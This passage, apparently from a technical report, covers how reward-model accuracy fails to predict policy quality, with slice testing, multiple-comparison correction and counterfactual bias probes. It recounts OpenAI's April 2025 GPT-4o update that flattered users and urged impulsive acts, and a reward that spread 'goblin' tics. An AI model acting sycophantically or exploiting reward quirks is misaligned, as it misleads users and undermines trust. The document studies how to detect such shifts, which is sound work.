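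The ranking of two reward models can reverse between benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2, ahead of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B at 64.8. But when Frick and colleagues had reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model, OffsetBias was right 64% of the time and Skywork 56%. Overall accuracy on this test also hides differences between subjects. InternLM2-7B-Reward was right in 60% of all pairs and 73% of the mathematics pairs, but in only 44% of the programming pairs, which is worse than guessing.

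Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy as a predictor by leaving out errors that their theory treats as harmless. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as wrong only if the worse answer scores at least as high as both the better answer and the policy's average for that prompt:

a pair is right if r(worse) < max(r(better), average reward of the policy).

Suppose a reward model gives the better kettle answer 0.4 and the worse one 0.9, while the policy's own answers average 1.0. Standard accuracy counts this ranking as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would move the policy away from both answers. A developer has to sample answers from the policy to calculate harm-aware accuracy, so its value for the same reward model can differ between policies.

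They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each against 13 reward models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. A second adjustment, which gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to generate, did not consistently help.

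The test prompts mattered more than the choice of formula. The correlations below 0.4 came from test pairs whose prompts the policy had trained on. When Shang and colleagues instead measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, it correlated negatively with the increase in true reward. They had relabelled the pairs according to ArmoRM and left out the Ties subset, so these accuracies are not official RewardBench 2 scores. Some of the 13 reward models also came from different families than the policies, a mismatch that had hurt results in Malik and colleagues' experiments and may have contributed here.

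| Experiment | Measure of the policy | Relation to the reward model's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best of 16 | Average of seven benchmarks | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | Average of nine benchmarks | Flat for scores from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Frick and colleagues, training and human votes | Ranking in Chatbot Arena | Negative among top reward models, on the first RewardBench |
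| Shang and colleagues, test on training prompts | Increase in ArmoRM's score | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Shang and colleagues, test on RewardBench 2 prompts | Increase in ArmoRM's score | Negative |

The weak positive correlation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* lies between these results. The experiments used different policies, algorithms and tests, so the rows are not directly comparable.

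### Narrow shifts in a policy that scores well

All of these outcome measures are themselves averages, so even a perfect predictor of them could miss a narrow shift. Suppose that 2% of users' prompts are about cooking, and that training has led a policy to name a brand in 60% of its answers to them. That is 1.2% of all answers. Suppose also that judges who compare the new policy with the old one prefer the old answer in 80% of those cases and are evenly split on the rest. The new policy's overall win rate is then

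0.012 · 20% + 0.988 · 50% = 49.64%.

In one check, Shang and colleagues had a GPT model compare policies on 500 prompts. At that sample size, the standard error of the win rate is 2.2 points, about six times the 0.36-point fall in this example. Detecting the fall with 80% power would take about 150,000 comparisons. In practice, the policy would probably also have improved at other things, so its win rate would be above 50%.

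Some measures can't detect this kind of change. Several of the benchmarks that Malik and colleagues used check only whether an answer is correct, so a correct solution to a mathematics problem gets the same score whether or not it flatters the user.

The shift may count as an improvement on other measures. If ArmoRM scores lists as highly as the training reward model does, a policy that overuses them gains true reward by this definition. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different reward model as the standard and with the GPT judge, so their comparison of accuracy measures doesn't depend on ArmoRM alone. But language models used as judges can favor the same traits. Human voters are a more independent check on brand names or odd phrasing, though they may also reward flattery.

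## Two cases at OpenAI: flattery and goblins

OpenAI has published accounts of two narrow shifts in reward that affected ChatGPT users. In April 2025, it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made the model too flattering. Between November 2025 and April 2026, a reward for playful writing led several models to mention goblins increasingly often. OpenAI did not publish a reward model's pairwise accuracy in either case, so neither proves that accuracy held steady while the reward shifted. Other broad measures, such as test scores and user ratings, did not reveal the shifts.

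### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them in a single model. The training used several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shaped the result.

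The April update changed how training used user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of the changes was the added reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that pass separate tests can still do harm together. For example, a frank answer might score 0.8 points higher than a flattering one. If two changes each cut that lead by 0.5 points, the frank answer stays ahead when either change is tested alone but falls 0.2 points behind when they are combined.

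Before launch, the model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests by clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had added the same kind of clicks to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn them through flattery would tend to do well in the test too.

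Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy either, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

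The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

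OpenAI published no figures for the test results, the testers' impressions or the amount of flattery after release. The company believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Confirming this would require training versions of the model that each leave out one change, and the published account describes no such experiment. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

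### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

In the same account, OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- treating problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- sometimes adding an opt-in test phase before release
- giving hands-on testing more weight
- improving offline evaluations and A/B tests
- testing more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave
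- announcing even subtle updates

It also said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Three months later, it published results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These comparisons used the latest GPT-4o rather than the withdrawn April update, so they don't show how sycophantic that update was.

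OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the reward and the test results, the improvement partly measures how well training fitted the model to that grader. Any form of flattery that the grader failed to detect could then remain after training and be missing from the test results.

When OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, it announced the change and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the announcement and opens with a complaint that "Great question!" had started to appear in answers. The announcement and the complaint could both be true if the tests did not count stock compliments as sycophancy. Emotional reliance was only a research topic in April 2025, but it had its own evaluation set by the October update covered in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System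 Card*.

OpenAI has also built tests of Model Spec compliance that include personality and tone. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These are overall rates, so they too can hide a narrow shift.

A newer method tests models on ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automatic grader then counted undesirable behaviours. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 13 cases in which the frequency of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did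 so in seven.

The simulation can miss changes even in a behaviour it tracks. Answers that encouraged emotional reliance occurred 12.6 times per 100,000 with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1. Their 20 categories do not include sycophancy or habits of wording. The method can be extended to other behaviours, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

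By July 2026 OpenAI was using these simulations in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card's table of contents has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still have tested for it.

### Goblins after GPT-5.1

The second shift took longer to recognize. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and later contrasted the habit with bugs that make an evaluation score collapse or a training metric jump.

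In March 2026, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, the model whose reasoning version followed the Model Spec 87% of the time. OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, but the parts that OpenAI published don't mention goblins.

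Even a 10-point fall in users' ratings of Nerdy responses would have lowered the average rating across all responses by only 0.25 points. The ratings may not have fallen at all, since users who chose a playful personality may enjoy an occasional mention of goblins.

### Comparing rewards with and without the word

The rise from one release to the next made OpenAI suspect its training for following personality instructions. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, so a comparison across tasks could have made the words look rewarded even if they weren't.

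OpenAI did not publish a formula, but a simple version for one reward signal and one dataset is

uplift = average over tasks of (mean reward with the word − mean reward without it).

The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

| Task | Mean reward with "goblin" | Mean reward without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain recursion | 0.72 | 0.64 | +0.08 |
| Summarize a tax rule | 0.41 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
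| Plan a garden | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| Uplift for the dataset | | | +0.04 |

An auditor repeats this for each reward signal and each dataset, then looks for a signal whose uplift is usually positive. In OpenAI's audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, with positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with positive uplift in 16. If positive and negative uplift were equally likely in each dataset, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more.

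OpenAI concluded that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The comparison supports a slightly weaker claim, because outputs that mention goblins probably differ from the others in more than one word. They may contain more jokes and livelier comparisons, which the Nerdy reward was meant to favour. The reward model might have scored these answers higher because they were playful, regardless of the goblins. Training would have made the word more common either way, as the Price equation in Soubki and colleagues' work implies. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to change only the metaphor in an answer.

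The audit also depended on knowing which word to look for, and OpenAI ran it after the habit had reached users. A developer who already suspected the word could run the same comparison during training, as soon as enough outputs contained it, because the outputs and their rewards are available then. Finding an unknown word requires a broader search.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

About a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see how this happened, the company tracked the words during training with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same factor in both conditions. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy outputs, they would rise from about 0.02% to 0.1% of the others. The habit could therefore spread to other responses while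 remaining concentrated in Nerdy ones.

From this pattern, OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. Reusing the model's outputs could then strengthen it. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If the chosen answers mention goblins, the next model starts out more likely to mention them and produces more such answers for later training. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

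GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with the fine-tuning data carrying the habit forward. The reward itself may also have contributed, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI did not measure the two effects separately.

The case led to an experiment on why some habits spread and others stay put. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviours included mentioning goblins and agreeing with users' incorrect solutions. The researchers then tested each of the resulting 120 models under other prompts and measured

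narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state without one. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Goblin mentions learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

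In a test with a playful prompt, narrowness for goblins was 61.9 percentage points, which means much of the habit stayed where the model had learned it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test after first training the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt. Narrowness fell to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Earlier training on a different behaviour without a system prompt could also make a later habit spread further. This may be relevant to OpenAI's models, which go through several stages of training. An important difference is that the models in the goblin experiments imitated answers that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward.

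### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed that the model often mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which covers all animals and creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

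OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 23 April 2026, six days before its account of the goblins. The card's tests on typical ChatGPT conversations covered disallowed content and deception. The Codex instruction did not change the trained model, and OpenAI's account includes a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

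## Choosing test cases: coverage and slices

OpenAI could trace the reward for goblins because it knew which word to look for. A developer who wants to find a narrow shift before training a policy usually doesn't know what to look for. The test set has to contain cases where the shift would change a score, and the developer has to examine those cases separately.

### Slices named in advance

A developer can start by listing the slices that matter and collecting cases for each. Slices are usually defined by topic. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) sorts prompts, mostly from real chats, into 49 scenarios. In 37 of them, grouped under 12 tasks such as coding and translation, the better answer is the more helpful one. In the other 12, which include privacy, hate and sexual content, it is the less harmful one. GPT-4 graded the answers, and in a sample, human annotators agreed with its choice on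 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

| Reward model, 2024 | Accuracy across 12 helpfulness tasks | Accuracy across 12 harmlessness scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 78.4 to 84.1 | 48.3 to 89.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.4 to 82.7 | 46.2 to 87.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 to 86.9 | 73.2 to 88.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 73.3 to 85.5 | 75.1 to 95.6 |

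All four reward models had their lowest harmlessness score on sexual content, where two of them scored below chance. Eurus did best on specialized advice, such as medical or legal questions, so a test set with many of those would have made it look safe. Coverage matters most when results on one slice are a poor guide to results on another. Zhou and colleagues also found that reward models ranked similarly on most helpfulness tasks, but a good rank on specialized advice did little to predict the rank on sex-related requests.

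Topic slices miss traits that occur in every topic, such as a formal tone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built around such traits. For each of its 1,097 items, language models wrote four answers to the same request, with different mixes of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the request, each worded to suit a different answer. In an item about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition, which suits the terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, which suits a longer, more casual one.

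This design stops a reward model from scoring well by giving fixed bonuses to certain traits. For any two of the four answers, one version of the request makes the first answer better and another makes the second better. A reward model that ignores the request gets exactly one of these two comparisons right, so its pairwise accuracy is 50% whatever traits it favours. It picks the best of the four answers 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 systems, at 70.0% overall, ranging from 65.9% on reasoning to 73.2% on safety. It picked the best answer 49.2% of the time.

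The gains and losses from a new bonus for formality could cancel out here, as they did for lists. Zhou and Li break their main results down by domain, so a developer looking for this shift would also have to split the comparisons by which answer is more formal. The benchmark is in English, language models wrote its requests and answers, and its five traits do not include flattery or brand names. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested six other preference dimensions separately and found that reward models struggled to capture several at once.

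User groups may also need their own slices, because a label can be right for most users and wrong for some. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators usually preferred answers with lists to answers in paragraphs, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs.

Some shifts appear only when two properties coincide, such as a cooking question and a brand name, but splitting a test set by combinations of properties soon leaves few pairs in each slice. *RMB* has about 17,000 pairs. If a fifth of them had a list in exactly one answer, splitting those by scenario and by which answer has the list would give 98 slices with an average of 35 pairs each. Developers can also test only the combinations they think of, and few would have thought to test for goblins.

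### Why the worst slice needs a minimum size

Reporting the lowest score among many slices can reveal a weakness that the average conceals, but small slices can also score low by chance. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 50 slices. With ten test pairs per slice, there is a 97% chance that at least one slice scores 70% or less, and a 47% chance that at least one scores 60% or less. With 200 pairs per slice, the lowest score is typically about 85%.

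Developers should therefore set a minimum size before they see the results, and count only independent cases towards it. *RMB*'s classification task has 164 pairs but only 36 prompts. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 points if all the pairs are independent, but 6.7 points if the model always gets the pairs for a given prompt either all right or all wrong.

A comparison also needs enough cases outside the slice. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) looked for properties of questions that were associated with more errors by a language model. It left out one property because 141 of 150 questions had it, which left only nine for comparison. A minimum slice size excludes the rarest slices. If one of those matters, the developer has to write more cases for it.

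### False alarms among many slices

Suppose a developer compares an old and a new reward model on 200 slices and calls a slice changed if its p-value is below 0.05. Even if nothing has changed, each slice has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the developer can expect about 10 false alarms (200 × 0.05).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction. The developer chooses q, the share of false alarms to tolerate among the reported slices, and sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest. The next step is to find the largest rank r at which

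p-value at rank r ≤ q · r / L.

The developer then reports the slices ranked 1 through r. The table shows invented p-values for L = 200 and q = 0.10.

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0160 | 0.0025 |

If every later p-value is also above its limit, the developer reports the first three slices. Over many such audits, false alarms make up at most 10% of the reported slices on average, if the p-values are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways.

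The correction makes small slices harder to use. The fifth p-value in the table comes from the earlier brand example, in which a reward model lost seven of ten pairs and gained none. It would pass only if at least 32 slices had p-values that low. If the brand slice were the only real change, it would need 12 losses and no gains, since 2 × (1/2)¹² is just under 0.0005. A developer who already suspects a certain brand should therefore test it separately before a broad search.

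Repantis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 115 questions about documents and checked 34 properties on part of the results. For 20 of these properties, the error rate differed by at least ten points between questions with and without the property. Only one had a p-value below 0.05, and this rose to 0.28 after correction. The difference in error rate for that property fell from 36 points to 5 on the remaining questions.

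Checking findings on fresh cases gives further protection against false positives. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still reported at least one in 5% to 7% of runs. Requiring the same pattern in held-out cases reduced this to less than 2%. But small test sets also miss real differences. The researchers' own screening method, which had no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed a true ten-point difference in less than 4% of simulations with 115 to 160 cases. Finding no difference in an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

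### Slices found by an algorithm

Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, without a list of groups to start from. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use three steps:

1. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups cases that are close together and on which the model made similar errors.
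3. The method compares each group with pieces of text embedded in the same space and chooses a description.

The second step needs information about both the content of the cases and the model's outputs. *AIA²* (2026) explains that clustering by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering by outputs alone groups unrelated cases together.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a group on which the model did badly. Some groups were rare, some had unreliable labels, and some broke a correlation that the model relied on, like the collapsed lungs without chest drains. *Domino* found the known group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

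Those settings used photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, so the success rate for reward models could be quite different. A developer could apply the method by embedding each prompt with its two answers, then clustering the pairs by embedding and by whether the reward model ranked them correctly. This would work only if the embedding reflected the trait that mattered. If it mostly reflected topic, pairs with bold text would be scattered across many clusters, and a preference for bold text would not stand out.

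Later methods address parts of the problem. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose which misclassified comments an annotator should check. The algorithm reached competitive accuracy on several slices of a toxicity dataset with 2% to 10% of the available slice-membership labels. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices in terms of concepts that a model uses for its predictions, but using it requires training an extra model. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for groups of text on which two language models perform differently, which is closer to comparing two versions of a reward model.

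*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) automates the search for individual failures in reward models. The method generates variants of an answer that should still rank as the better or worse of its pair but receive inconsistent scores. Training on corrected variants for the most influential 5% of pairs made the reward model more robust. A developer would still have to work out what the failures had in common.

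Slices proposed by an algorithm need the same checks as any others. On the 115 document questions, the search tool SliceLine found a group with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. The group combined three properties, but none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues tested passed a significance test after correction.

### What preference data can measure

A developer can also look for possible shifts in the preference data, before training a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds traits in a dataset without a list to start from. It has three steps:

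1. It embeds both answers in each pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features of these differences, with about four active in a typical pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A second language model applies that description to other pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if the results match its values.
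3. A regression estimates how well each feature predicts the label, after allowing for length.

For a feature with value z, the regression is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · (length of A − length of B)),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. A positive β means that annotators tended to choose answers with more of the feature.

The first two steps don't use the labels and show which preferences the dataset can measure, meaning the traits that differ between the two answers. For example, a dataset can't measure a preference for a brand if no pair has the brand's name in only one answer. The third step shows which preferences the annotators expressed. A developer can run the first two steps on a test set before paying anyone to label it, to see which shifts it could reveal.

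How developers generate the answers strongly affects what a dataset can measure. Community Alignment and PRISM gave annotators the same instructions, but the answers from PRISM's 21 language models differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed more in content.

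Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. The table shows how much a trait changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
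| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

In the data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one answer correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference, so a reward model trained on both datasets would receive conflicting signals.

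The sustainability result shows how a narrow shift could arise by accident. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts where it came up. A reward model could learn a general penalty for sustainability and apply it to questions where the topic is relevant.

The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, to correct the votes against refusals. They then trained one reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. Correcting the labels raised the Safety score on RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, while scores on the other subsets stayed within the margin of error. Chance level is 25%, so the model trained on the original labels actively preferred the wrong answers.

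Even the corrected score is far below INF-ORM's 96.4% in the earlier table. Because refusing is always right in that subset, the gain doesn't show whether the reward model learned to recognize harmful requests or just to score refusals higher. A slice of harmless requests that sound dangerous would distinguish between these explanations.

The features captured about two thirds of the predictive signal that a conventional reward model extracted from the same data. In 60% of cases, an annotator's written explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones.

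However, the method shows correlations, so a feature may predict votes without causing them. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is correct. With only 32 features per dataset, a brand that appears in one pair in 200 would probably not get its own feature.

### Cases where reward models disagree

Another way to choose cases is to look for pairs of answers that two reward models score very differently. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, did this with ten reward models. They took 1,000 prompts and generated five answers to each with language models drawn from a pool of 20. Every reward model scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, they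 then looked for the answers y₁ and y₂ with the largest

gap = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|.

If A scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.3 and B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8. Computing the gap requires no labels, so the pool can be very large. Luo and colleagues kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest gaps for each of the 45 pairs of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer in each pair was better. This took 450 verdicts, instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every possible pair of answers. On a sample of 200, the judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 94.5% of the time.

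The resulting ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led that benchmark when Fein and colleagues tested it, came last and agreed with the judge in 24.9% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6% agreement, though it ranks 14th of 19 systems on *RMB*.

The method ranks reward models on their most extreme disagreements, which may be rare in ordinary use, so a rate of 24.9% doesn't mean that a reward model is usually wrong. When two reward models choose opposite answers, only one can agree with the judge, and the ten rates average almost exactly 50%. The rates also depend on the judge's taste. In one case, both answers correctly dismissed the myth that lemmings commit mass suicide by jumping off cliffs, and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. Fein and colleagues found that newer Skywork models often penalized long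 answers, so a judge that favors detail would rank them low.

Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model on 4,500 of these cases. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score on Focus fell from 64.2% to 58.8%.

### Comparing two versions of one reward model

The same rule could compare an old and a new version of one reward model, although Luo and colleagues used it only to compare different ones. In this application, the developer would score a large pool of answers with both versions and calculate

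change in lead = [new(y₁) − new(y₂)] − [old(y₁) − old(y₂)].

In the kettle example, the brand bonus of 0.5 left accuracy unchanged but reduced the lead by 0.5, so the change in lead shows the shift even in pairs that keep their order.

Suppose 500 of the pool's 100,000 pairs name the brand in exactly one answer, and retraining alone changes leads at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a brand bonus of 1, about 335 pairs change by more than 1 point, and about 250 of them are brand pairs. Someone reading those 335 pairs would soon notice the brand, especially as the change nearly always favours the answer that names it. With a bonus of 0.5, brand pairs make up only about one in seven of the 335 largest changes. That is nearly 30 times their share of the pool, but a reader could easily miss them.

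As before, a copy of the old version retrained with a new random seed shows how much change to expect from retraining alone. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses three measures of disagreement that could be used here: the number of answer pairs that two reward models order differently, that number as a share of all pairs, and how often the models choose the same top answer. If the new version disagrees with the old one more than the retrained copy does, the new data or settings have probably changed something. Like accuracy, these measures are averages, so a level of disagreement similar to the retrained copy's doesn't rule out a narrow shift.

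Developers of production systems already compare reward model versions more simply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) scores successive reward models on each old and new batch of preference data, and reports little loss on earlier batches. These scores can show that a new version has forgotten something, but each one still averages over many traits.

Research on other kinds of updates also supports comparing cases individually. *RAGFlip* (2026) compares them for upgrades to search systems, where results for some queries can get worse even when the average improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to open language models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which correct answers became wrong. No other signal was the best predictor for every update. A developer therefore has to run both versions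 and can't retest only the cases where the old one had low confidence.

The largest changes reveal little about small shifts in common traits. If lists gain a bonus of 0.1 and background variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, pairs with lists will hardly stand out at the top of the ranking. Averaging works better. Over 2,000 independent pairs in which exactly one answer has a list, the standard error of the average change is 0.3 / √2,000, or about 0.007, so a bonus of 0.1 is easy to detect. To search for such traits without naming them in advance, a developer could use the features from the first two steps of *What's In My Human Feedback?* to predict the change in lead instead of the annotators' labels.

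Comparing versions of a reward model misses any preference they share. If the old model already favoured lists as much as the new one does, both will score lists higher by the same margin, and only a test against human judgement or known correct answers can show the problem.

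## Testing one trait at a time with edited answers

Unedited answers that differ in one trait usually differ in others too, as OpenAI's outputs with and without goblins probably did. To isolate a trait, a tester can edit an answer so that only the trait changes, then have the reward model score both versions, which are called a counterfactual pair. The method comes from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. In one test, swapping place names in tweets about airlines changed the output of Google's sentiment classifier 20.8% of the time.

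### Bias strength

The bias strength of a trait is the average score difference between the two versions:

bias strength = average of [r(x, answer with the trait) − r(x, answer without it)],

taken over prompts x and the pairs of answers to each. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | With the brand | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descale a kettle | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Clean a coffee machine | 1.6 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
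| Remove limescale from a tap | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Unblock a sink | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Bias strength | | | +0.4 |

With only four pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the reward model probably favours the brand, but the size of the bonus is uncertain.

This test needs no labels, and it detects a bonus too small to change any ranking. It also avoids the shortage of test cases for rare traits, because 62 prompts yield 62 useful pairs, whereas the earlier example needed 62,000 random pairs.

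To find out whether retraining introduced a preference, a developer can score the same edited pairs with both versions of the reward model and subtract the old bias strength from the new one. With the background variation of 0.3 points assumed earlier, 100 independent pairs give a standard error of 0.03, so a new bonus of 0.5 would be easy to detect. However, the developer has to decide which trait to test before the answers can be edited.

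### Letting a language model propose the traits

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models come up with the traits. They count a trait as a bias if its bias strength is positive and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the trait less than half the time, with ties counting as half. Their search covers one topic at a time:

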